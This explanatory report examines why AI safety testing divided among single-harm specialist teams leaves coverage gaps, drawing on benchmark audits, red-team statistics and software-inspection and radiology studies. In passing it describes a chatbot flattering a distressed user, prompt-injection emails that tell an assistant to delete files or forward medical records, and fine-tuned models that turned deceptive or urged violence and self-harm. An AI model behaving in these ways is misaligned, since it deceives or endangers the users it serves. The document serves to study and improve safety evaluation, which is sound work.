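# Coverage gaps in AI safety testing: why teams that test for one harm leave other risks unexamined

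## What coverage means and how testing is divided among specialists

AI safety testing means examining an AI system for ways it could cause harm, before its release and sometimes afterwards. Most testers specialise. Some look for bias, some try to get a system to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and some measure how much it could help someone build a weapon. The problem of coverage is whether this separate work together examines the whole system.

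Suppose a company builds a chatbot for everyday conversation. Fairness researchers send it pairs of prompts that differ only in the religion of a job applicant, and the answers match. Security testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and the chatbot still refuses. After the release, a user who has hardly slept for days writes that he finally sees everything clearly and will give up his job and his friends, and the chatbot congratulates him on his courage. Both teams did their work properly, but nobody tested whether the chatbot flatters people in distress, because nobody was assigned to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar real case involving an update to GPT-4o.

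### The basic terms

A risk category is a class of harm that people organise tests around, such as bias, privacy leakage or cyber misuse. A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong, and each category contains many. In the self-harm category, for instance, a chatbot may give dangerous instructions, or it may refuse to talk to a person who needs help. A single-harm team is a group of testers whose task, skills and measure of success all fall within one risk category.

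Testers mainly use benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models, but it covers only what its makers included. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail. Red-teamers can change their approach partway through and may find problems that nobody had listed in advance, if their assignment allows it.

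Testing a system is called first-party evaluation when its developer does it and third-party evaluation when anyone else does. Developers report the tests they ran on a released model in a document called a system card.

Coverage is the share of relevant risk categories, failure modes and conditions of use that testing has examined, and a coverage gap is a relevant category, failure mode or condition that no test examines. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the aim of red teaming as a view of a system's entire "harm surface". To calculate coverage, a tester needs a full list of what could go wrong, and nobody has one, since there are failures nobody has yet thought to look for. A claim of 90% coverage can therefore only mean 90% of a list that somebody wrote. Developers don't always commit to extending that list. *Evaluating AI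 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's written safety framework 0% for procedures to discover new kinds of risk, although the developer may do more in practice than it has put in writing.

### Three levels of coverage

The broadest level is coverage across categories, meaning whether anyone tested for a class of harm at all. Nobody tested the invented chatbot for flattery. A test's name can make this kind of gap hard to notice. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. That is sensible to measure, and Artificial Analysis presents the index as a first step. But a buyer can learn little from a good score about how a model treats a user who hasn't asked for anything forbidden.

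Coverage within a category concerns how many of its failure modes the tests reach. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which maps 40 benchmarks for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence), warns that a category can look well covered even when the testing methods are narrow. For example, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has pointed out that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals. That model would still fail a person in crisis, and a coverage report that only marks self-harm as tested would not show this.

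Coverage also depends on the conditions of use. A model may behave well when asked a single question but badly in a long conversation, since people often extract harmful material by escalating gradually. Ryan quotes the company as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". An agent that reads web pages or emails can encounter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in that material. During long tasks, software may summarise an agent's earlier work to save space, and the summary may drop a safety instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found no benchmark that tests for this last failure.

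Safety tests run only in English can miss unsafe replies in other languages. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put the same 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and by now old open model, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another model labelled each reply safe or unsafe. It marked none of the 75 English replies as unsafe, so an English-only test would have found no unsafe replies. In the other languages it marked 35 of 375 replies as unsafe (9.3%), with between five and eight in each language. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the true rates were equal (p = 0.0013), but that calculation treats the 375 replies as independent, though they come from only 75 requests. No native speakers checked the labels, and faults in translation or labelling could explain some of the 35.

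Because the levels multiply, ten risk categories, six languages, short and long conversations, and use with and without tools produce 240 combinations. A developer that tests all ten categories with single English questions and no tools covers every category but only 10 of the 240 combinations, or about 4%. Somebody has to decide which of the other combinations need their own test, since many will not.

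### Who tests what

AI companies' own descriptions show how they divide testing. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes three groups of pre-release tests. Safety evaluations check whether the model follows the company's usage policy on topics such as child exploitation and self-harm. Risk assessments cover cyber harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measure "uplift", the added ability a person gains from the model's help. Bias evaluations compare answers to prompts from opposing political viewpoints, and check whether answers about jobs or healthcare change when a prompt mentions gender, race or religion. Anthropic has a Safeguards team for misuse. Elsewhere, it also lists a Frontier Red Team and an Alignment Science team, which publish research on emerging risks.

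A company can test for a failure mode without letting the result block a release. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, while its tests for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception were used more to track progress. It promised to let such behaviour block launches in future.

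Recent system cards cover much more than the invented chatbot's two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on robustness to jailbreaks and prompt injection, on health, on hallucinations and on alignment, which here includes whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities under three headings: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) includes evaluations of user wellbeing. These chapters show how a developer sorts its tests, but the same people may have run several of them. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives more direct evidence of specialised staff, reporting that specialist teams do Google DeepMind's manual red teaming.

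Governments have divided testing by remit. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* directed the institute towards chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. OpenAI also lists the institute as an outside evaluator of GPT-6 Astra's alignment, so its work extends beyond weapons and crime. Separate public exercises have tested for bias. Kennedy and colleagues describe one, a red-teaming challenge on multilingual and multicultural bias that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran across nine countries in late 2024.

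Outside specialists take on even narrower assignments. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers only biological misuse. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. The finding shows the benefit of specialisation, since a general tester would probably not have made it in eighteen days. Other assignments are limited in access as well as in subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, assesses only that section and is based solely on Anthropic's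 internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

Some testing firms run both public and private tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and also runs private tests for AI laboratories.

Companies that build products on other companies' models have the fewest resources for testing. Kennedy and colleagues observe that most people who can do expert testing at scale work for the AI laboratories, and that application developers may simply trust the underlying model to be safe. If the invented chatbot were such a product, its maker might have run no tests for distress and assumed the laboratory had.

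### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of this arrangement often run three claims together:

- (a) a specialist team does not test outside its area;
- (b) all the teams together leave areas untested;
- (c) specialisation is the cause.

A specialist team stays within its area almost by definition. The exceptions are testers who happen to find something outside their assignment and red teams with open-ended assignments. OpenAI, for example, wants its red teaming to uncover new risks as well as test known ones.

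Specialisation means that no single team examines everything relevant, but a coverage gap exists only if all the teams together leave something relevant unexamined. For example, the British institute's remit leaves out bias, but the minister responsible told the UK Parliament that his own department addresses bias and freedom of speech. The institute's remit alone does not show whether the department examines models for bias with anything like the institute's technical depth.

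A researcher has to add up everyone's tests to show that an area remains untested, but Gray Swan, which has a commercial interest in the point, notes that the laboratories keep much of their evaluation data private. Among public benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found a pronounced imbalance across the 210 it reviewed. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found no public benchmark questions on several capabilities and tendencies relevant to the EU's AI Act, including the ability to do AI research. Yet by November 2026 OpenAI was reporting evaluations of AI self-improvement in a system card. Either developers had added such tests in the meantime or they had already been running them privately, and a researcher cannot determine which by counting public benchmarks.

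The causal claim is the hardest to establish. Gaikwad offers an analogy from cryptography, where academics long judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993, the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. The academics' training had directed their attention to one kind of attack. The analogy is suggestive, but the cryptographers may have missed these problems as much because there was no second team of specialists as because the first was too narrow.

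Commercial incentives could also produce these gaps. Tests cost money and can delay a launch, and a company may override its testers' warnings. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on the basis of users' approval, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls the release premature. Testing is expensive for outsiders too. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that one run of HELM, a Stanford suite of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

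Coverage gaps also arise because some harms are difficult to measure. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. Testers can check whether a model's statements are accurate, but they need a study with human participants to learn whether people believe the false ones, and a study of the wider systems in which people use the model to learn how those statements spread. Even a team devoted entirely to misinformation would face this difficulty.

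In other cases, testers know which harm to look for but lack a method for measuring it. Measuring harm from a months-long attachment to a chatbot requires studies that follow users over time, and Weidinger and colleagues found too few of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, where no test before release would find them.

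Each explanation implies a different pattern of gaps. If specialisation is the cause, gaps should cluster at the borders between teams' assignments, and mixed teams with the same budget should find more of them. If the cause is difficulty with measurement, gaps should persist even well within one team's assignment. If incentives are the cause, gaps should appear where a bad result threatens a launch. If the method is missing, every developer should have the same gap until somebody invents the method. More than one explanation can be true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) now lists mental-health tests with simulated users alongside separate tests for jailbreaks and hallucinations. Adding these specialised tests moved OpenAI towards closing a gap similar to the invented chatbot's. That is some evidence against the view that only generalists can close such gaps, but it doesn't explain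 why the tests were missing.

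## Why dividing tests by harm can leave gaps, and when it pays

Specialisation could leave coverage gaps in four ways. A failure may fall between two teams' remits, so neither looks for it. Testers may overlook one problem because they are searching for another. Fixing a problem in one category may change how the model behaves in another, which nobody retests. And people may read a pass in one area as a pass for the whole system. Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from other fields, and some of it favours specialists. How much specialists help depends largely on what their expertise costs, so a budget is the easiest place to start.

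### Dividing 100 days among ten areas

In an invented example, a developer has ten areas to test, each with one hidden failure, and can pay for 100 tester-days. A tester who searches an area for t days has a probability of 1 − exp(−0.05t) of finding its failure. Each extra day adds less than the one before. The first ten days give a 39% chance of success, while the ten days after day 40 add only about five percentage points.

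If the developer spends 50 days on each of two areas, it can expect to find 1.84 failures. If it spends ten days on each of the ten areas, it can expect to find 3.93. Under these assumptions, spreading the days across more areas always increases the expected number of failures found, because a day of testing is more likely to find a failure in an untested area than in one that has already been partly tested.

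Now suppose testers need 8 days to learn an area before they can search it. If they cover ten areas, they have only two days to search each one, and the expected yield drops to 0.95. With two areas, the expected yield is still 1.76, because they lose only 8 of the 50 days in each.

| Areas tested | Days per area | Expected finds with no learning | Expected finds after 8 days' learning per area |
|---|---|---|---|
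| 2 | 50 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.85 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.16 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 3.72 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.93 | 0.95 |

The best plan now covers four areas and leaves six untested. Every other way of dividing the days would find fewer failures on average, though an auditor might see the six untested areas as a sign of negligence. The choice of plan is also quite sensitive to how many days it takes to learn each area. At six days per area, testing all ten is still slightly better than testing two (1.81 against 1.78), but at seven days it is clearly worse (1.39 against 1.77).

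Specialists have already spent the time needed to learn their area. If the developer could hire ten people who each knew a different area, ten days from each would bring the yield back to 3.93. The example is therefore a case for covering every area with people who already know it, rather than a case for generalists. Gaps appear when the developer can find such people for only some of the areas.

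The example treats all failures as equally serious, but a real developer would have to weight the areas by severity. It also assumes that learning one area doesn't help with the next, and that somebody has listed all ten areas correctly.

### Failures between remits

In the example, every failure falls within one area, but real failures may span more than one. Suppose an assistant reads its user's email. The privacy team asks it in conversation for other people's personal data, and it refuses. The security team sends emails with hidden instructions to delete files, and it ignores them. Neither team tries an email whose hidden instructions tell the assistant to forward medical records to a stranger. Both teams are responsible for that test, so each can reasonably assume the other has run it. Ten areas form 45 pairs, and developers are unlikely to staff a team for each one.

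There is little direct evidence on how often dividing tests by harm leaves gaps. The closest experiments are on software inspection, in which people look for mistakes in a description of what a program should do before anyone writes the program. These experiments are also the best evidence for dividing the work.

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues report two runs of an experiment with professional developers at NASA, a pilot with 12 people in 1994 and a second with 14 in 1995. On the first day, the developers reviewed documents in their usual way. Two days later, each learned to read from the viewpoint of a designer, a tester or a user, and reviewed different documents. The designers sketched a design from the document, the testers wrote test cases, and the users drafted a manual, and they all recorded the defects they noticed as they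 worked. The researchers had planted the defects, so they could calculate what share each person found.

There were too few people to form real teams, so the researchers simulated them by pooling the defects that three individual readers had found, and averaged the results over all possible teams. In 1995, teams with one reader from each viewpoint found 62.4% of the defects in documents about a cash machine and a parking garage, while teams using the usual method found 48.2%. On documents from NASA's own field, the figures were 85.3% and 79.3%. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.0007 and p = 0.039). The viewpoint teams also found more defects in the pilot, by 52.9% to 44.3% and by 31.3% to 30.1%, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

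Individual readers gained less than teams did. Their only significant gain was in 1995, on the cash machine and garage documents, where they found 32% of defects with a viewpoint and 25% without one. This suggests that some of the teams' advantage came from having members who noticed different things. One developer said they liked the method because they got confused when they tried to take on every role at once.

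Practice could explain part of the improvement in this experiment, because everyone used the usual method first and the assigned viewpoint second, and no control group used the usual method twice. Later experiments repeated the comparison with other documents and readers. In one, 18 practitioners inspected software designs, and teams with assigned viewpoints found 58% of the defects on average and did better than teams with checklists.

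In the experiment, the viewpoints together also missed some defects. For the cash machine document in 1995, Basili and colleagues had planted 29 defects, but the counts they give for each viewpoint add up to 23. All three viewpoints therefore missed about six (the number is approximate because the researchers revised their defect lists slightly during grading). On one of the NASA documents, the counts add up to 15 out of 15. The counts don't show whether the six missed defects fell outside all three viewpoints or were just hard to spot.

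The NASA results apply only partly to AI testing. The developers all read the whole document, and their viewpoint only changed what they did with it. Single-harm teams usually ask the system different questions. A closer equivalent would be to have testers use the whole chatbot as a teenager, a nurse or a fraudster might. The documents were also short, at 16 to 27 pages, and had a known number of defects, whereas nobody knows how many failures a chatbot has. And the developers learned their viewpoints in a training session, while expertise in biological weapons takes years. The results support giving testers different assignments instead of the same one, but provide much less evidence on whether those assignments should follow categories of harm.

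An earlier experiment by Porter, summarised by Basili and colleagues, comes closer to answering that question. Porter assigned each reader a class of defect to look for, such as inconsistent data types or missing information. These readers found about 35% more defects than readers who used a checklist or no particular method. They were also no worse at finding defects outside their assigned class, which counts against the idea that a narrow assignment makes people miss everything else.

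### Missing what nobody asked for

The best-known evidence for that idea comes from radiology. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules (small abnormal growths). The last scan included a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it. They had enough time to notice it, spending an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

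Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers on it and points out that all 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla too, so the experiment can't show whether expertise helps or hurts.

Experiments with real medical findings matter more than ones with gorillas because they test whether radiologists notice things they need to find. Hults and colleagues describe one in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes, but 33 radiologists failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes.

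By contrast, in another experiment, researchers told radiology staff that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney, which gave them a reason to concentrate on that organ. The staff searched it more thoroughly but didn't detect a significantly larger share of its abnormalities than of those in the other organ. Hults and colleagues warn that many of these studies can't separate inattentional blindness from other kinds of oversight. For instance, monitoring for incidental findings is part of a radiologist's job, so such findings are never wholly unexpected.

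A narrow assignment seems to help with the assigned target. Neuroradiologists who routinely read MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. The trade-off is the same as in the ten-area example, except that the limited resource is attention instead of days.

Tools that make the assigned task easier can narrow attention further. In one experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a small camera through a model cadaver that contained a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve. Of the 17 people who used an ordinary display, 12 noticed at least one of these. People whose display outlined the anatomy steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either. A later experiment, in which participants only watched a video of surgery, found no such difference in what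 they noticed, perhaps because they had less to do.

None of these people were testing AI, and reading a chatbot's replies differs from reading a scan. Much AI testing doesn't depend on human attention, because a program scores the replies. But automated scoring can also miss problems. A program that only counts refusals will not record that one of them was insulting, which a human reader might have noticed.

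Hults and colleagues suggest that a second review by people with different expectations may help where inattentional blindness is the cause. AI developers could try this with little extra work by having the bias team read transcripts that the jailbreak team has already produced. This would not require generalists, because specialists could review each other's material.

### When a repair affects another category

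Developers change models in response to test results, and a change meant to reduce one harm can affect others. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys such side effects in machine learning. One example is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs with small alterations designed to fool it. The model becomes better at resisting such inputs but more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from people with a certain illness, an attacker who finds that someone's record was included learns that person's diagnosis. A security team would see its results improve, and only a new privacy test would reveal the increased privacy risk.

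Duddu and colleagues conjecture that most such interactions arise from overfitting and memorisation. An overfitted model does better on its training data than on new data. Researchers measure memorisation one record at a time, comparing how likely the model is to label the record correctly when it was in the training data and when it was not. Suppose the probability is 0.95 with the record in the training data and 0.40 without it. The model's memorisation of that record is then 0.55. Attackers exploit this kind of difference to infer whether a record was in the training data, so a defence that increases memorisation makes the attack easier. People with unusual records are more exposed, because models tend to memorise outliers.

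A repair can also have helpful side effects. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence, which makes both membership inference and the reconstruction of training data harder. The framework of Duddu and colleagues gives a reason to retest other categories of harm after a repair. But it mostly concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and can't be used to estimate how often retesting a chatbot would reveal side effects.

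Language models provide a more dramatic case of a change that spreads. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at one task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, and others suggested violence as a quick way to get money or argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A team that tested only the model's programming would have found the insecure code but missed these answers.

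Later studies have reproduced the effect with other models and other data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates from about 17% to 35%, depending on the model and the subject of the training data. Training on well-behaved examples rarely produced any. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets don't lead to comparable misalignment, so extra training alone can't explain it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across the questions researchers use to detect it.

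This unevenness matters for coverage, because most researchers have measured emergent misalignment with a short list of open questions and a single overall score. Domingues and colleagues compared that method with separate tests for eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, which gave 104 combinations. They removed test questions on the subject of the training data, so that a model trained on insecure code received no questions about malware. For each behaviour they then calculated

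shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0.31 means the rate of bad behaviour moved 31% of the way from where it started to 100%. For example, a model that was deceptive in 50% of its answers would now be deceptive in about 66%.

Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the standard eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on faulty mathematics also produced a score of 0.00, but it shifted deception by 0.31. Anyone who relied on the standard score would have concluded that neither dataset had any effect.

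Across the 104 combinations, the standard score correlated strongly with the average shift (ρ = 0.84), so it still gives a fair idea of how much a model has changed. It is much worse at showing which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical standard scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer could reasonably use a short, broad test as a first check, but a low score would not justify skipping the specialised tests.

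These results call for caution because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and relied on language models to judge the answers. The model with the largest average shift, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be due to reduced ability. The two newest models barely moved on average, although one of them, Gemma-4-31B, shifted by 0.425 on deception. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on anything, possibly because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture.

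Emergent misalignment also shouldn't be treated as a typical side effect of safety work, because in most of these experiments researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples, which no developer would do to repair a chatbot. But Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. This effect is milder, but it concerns companies that customise somebody else's model for ordinary purposes, and they have good reason to test the result well outside the subject they trained it on.

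### What a passed test proves

Suppose now that a specialist team has done its work and found nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much this should change anyone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model produces harmful output at some worrying rate p, or that it does so at an acceptable rate, which in most of Kaur's examples is half of p. If n prompts count as independent trials, a model with harm rate p passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing this by the same probability for the acceptable rate gives the likelihood ratio

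Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

To update on a clean result, we multiply the odds of the worrying hypothesis by Λ. If Λ is near 1, we have learned almost nothing from the result.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts gives a ratio of about 0.07. Someone who began with even odds would now put the chance of the worrying rate at about 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person would only move from 50% to about 44%. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

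| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of the worrying rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of the worrying rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size is strong evidence against common harms, but testing for rarer harms soon requires an impractically large benchmark. If 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can run, a clean result cuts the odds by less than half when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, so a developer needs another kind of evidence.

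Kaur's analysis strengthens the case for specialists, because a skilled team's failure to break a model can be strong evidence that the model is acceptable. Suppose that a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough, and the team must also succeed much less often against acceptable ones. These percentages are illustrative. To measure a team's success rate against dangerous models, a developer would have to run the team against a model that it knows to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that developers almost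 never report doing so.

These calculations apply only to the kind of input the testers used. To explain why, Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that is harmful only on inputs that the test almost never includes but that users send almost all the time. The test will find no harm, while the harm rate in real use is close to 100%. Testing more prompts of the same kind won't help. Any conclusion about real use requires a further assumption that links the tested inputs to the untested ones.

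Gaikwad's translated requests are a real example. None of the 75 English requests drew an unsafe reply, which puts the rate for such requests below about 3.9%, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to English, so it is consistent with the 9.3% rate in the other languages. Similarly, a thousand safe answers about biological weapons set no upper limit on how often a chatbot flatters a user in distress.

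A pass in one category could be some evidence about another if the two tend to move together and somebody has measured how closely. In data from Domingues and colleagues, the standard score explained 79% of the variance in anti-human sentiment but only 28% of the variance in deception. Those figures describe changes after fine-tuning, so a developer can't simply apply them to the categories in a system card.

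Kaur also compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur lacked the public data to check.

Even within its own category, a clean result is usually weaker evidence than the same number of independent prompts would give. Benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same template, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur's harm rates are also assumptions drawn from a sparse literature, so the table is a guide to how large a test a claim needs, but it can't show how safe any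 particular model is.

The results of several teams can also be hard to combine. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when the share of attacks that succeed counts as a measurement of safety. According to Kaur's summary of their answer, the conditions for comparing these figures across systems are rarely met. One team's 2% and another's 5% may reflect different attacks and scoring rules, so their average would be hard to interpret.

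Kaur shows that it is a mistake to treat a pass in one area as a pass overall, but not how often buyers or regulators make that mistake. They have little to protect them from it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the number of harmful outputs and the number of trials. Without both figures, a reader can't calculate how much a pass proves, even in the category the developer tested.

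## Audits of published tests and developers' reports

Kaur read nine documents to see how much their results could prove. Other researchers have audited hundreds of published tests and reports to find out which risks they cover. An audit can count the tests that exist, the tests that developers use, or the results that developers publish, and these counts can differ widely. For example, few developers may run a good test for bias, and those that do may keep the results private.

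### Tests of the model without its users

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), one of the earlier surveys, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected existing safety tests for systems that generate text, images, audio or video and sorted them into three layers. Capability tests examine the model and its components, for example by checking whether an image generator reproduces stereotypes. Human interaction tests examine what happens when people use the system, such as whether it serves some groups worse than others. Systemic impact studies look for effects on society, such as a loss of trust in shared media.

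"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" (2023) reviewed published safety tests and found that they covered few risks overall. Most tests examined an AI system in isolation, which the paper calls the capability layer, and very few examined effects on users or society. Systems that handle images, audio or video had fewer tests than systems that handle only text.

The survey draws on the history of safety engineering to explain why this matters. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to assess each component or step separately, then treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole. According to Weidinger and colleagues, this approach fails where software and people interact freely, because harm can come from the interaction even when every component works. They didn't discuss teams that each test for one harm, but adding up the results of such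 teams involves a similar assumption.

The survey describes the tests of 2023. Developers have since added many more, but the imbalance remains in at least one respect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 benchmarks in 2026 and found that 143 (68%) rely on isolated exchanges in which the model answers once. Such tests can't show what a person does with the answer.

### Known and unknown risks in 210 benchmarks

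The review's main purpose was to find out how far benchmarks cover risks beyond the familiar ones. The researchers searched preprints and the proceedings of major conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for papers that introduce a benchmark on safety, ethics, bias, privacy or a related subject. They placed each benchmark in one of four cells, depending on whether safety testers are aware of the risk and whether anyone understands it. Risk managers call this grid the Rumsfeld matrix, after the former US defence secretary.

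| | Somebody understands the risk | Nobody understands it well yet |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testers are aware of it | Known knowns: 170 benchmarks (81%) | Known unknowns: 33 (16%) |
| Safety testers are not aware of it | Unknown knowns: 5 (2%) | Unknown unknowns: 2 (1%) |

Known knowns are risks that researchers have documented and can measure routinely. Tests for them include ToxiGen, which uses established prompts to measure toxic text, and benchmarks that send a model a fixed list of jailbreaks. Known unknowns are failures that testers expect without knowing what form they will take. GPTFuzz looks for these by automatically varying existing jailbreaks to find new ones that work.

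Unknown knowns are problems that researchers in another field understand but safety testers overlook. One is distribution shift, in which a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. Robustness researchers have studied this for years, but the reviewers found few safety benchmarks that test for it. CARNOVEL is an exception that treats such a failure as a safety problem, not just a drop in performance.

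Unknown unknowns are failures that nobody foresaw, so a benchmark in this cell has to be able to reveal problems its makers did not expect. Perez and colleagues had language models write the test questions, and the results revealed sycophancy that nobody had anticipated. LLMArena lets several models interact, and they showed harmful behaviour that its makers had not set out to provoke.

The figure of two is less alarming than it looks because the sample includes only benchmarks. Open-ended red teaming would appear in it only if somebody had turned it into a benchmark. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 (89%) use data fixed in advance, so their makers nearly always had to know what they were looking for. The count therefore shows that few benchmarks are designed to find unanticipated risks, but developers may still look for them in other ways.

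A risk can also become known without developers adding it to their release tests. Sycophancy stopped being an unknown unknown once Perez and colleagues described it, yet it still got past OpenAI's tests in the GPT-4o update of 2025.

The unknown knowns are the most relevant to specialisation. If dividing research into specialities causes gaps, we should find risks that one group understands and another never tests for, and the reviewers give several examples. But the five benchmarks in this cell do test for such risks, and nobody has counted how many such risks exist, so we can't say what share the five cover. One of the reviewers' examples is data contamination, in which test questions have leaked into a model's training data. This makes a test unreliable but doesn't directly hurt users.

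According to the review, only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out. The wording is ambiguous, because benchmarks that specify "the risks they uncover" could be listing the risks they detect or the risks they don't cover. The second reading seems more likely, since the count appears under a recommendation to list what a benchmark excludes, and most of the examples are limitations. A jailbreak benchmark could follow this recommendation by stating that it does not test long conversations.

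The percentages are less precise than they appear. After a trial on ten items, the researchers divided the benchmarks among themselves, and a second researcher checked each one. They call their counts "indicative trends". They stopped adding benchmarks at about 160, when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, and then coded 50 more to be sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist, but a weaker basis for estimating what share of all benchmarks belongs to each kind, which would need a random sample. The count also gives a benchmark that every large developer runs the same weight as one that nobody has used since its publication.

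### What 194,955 questions leave out

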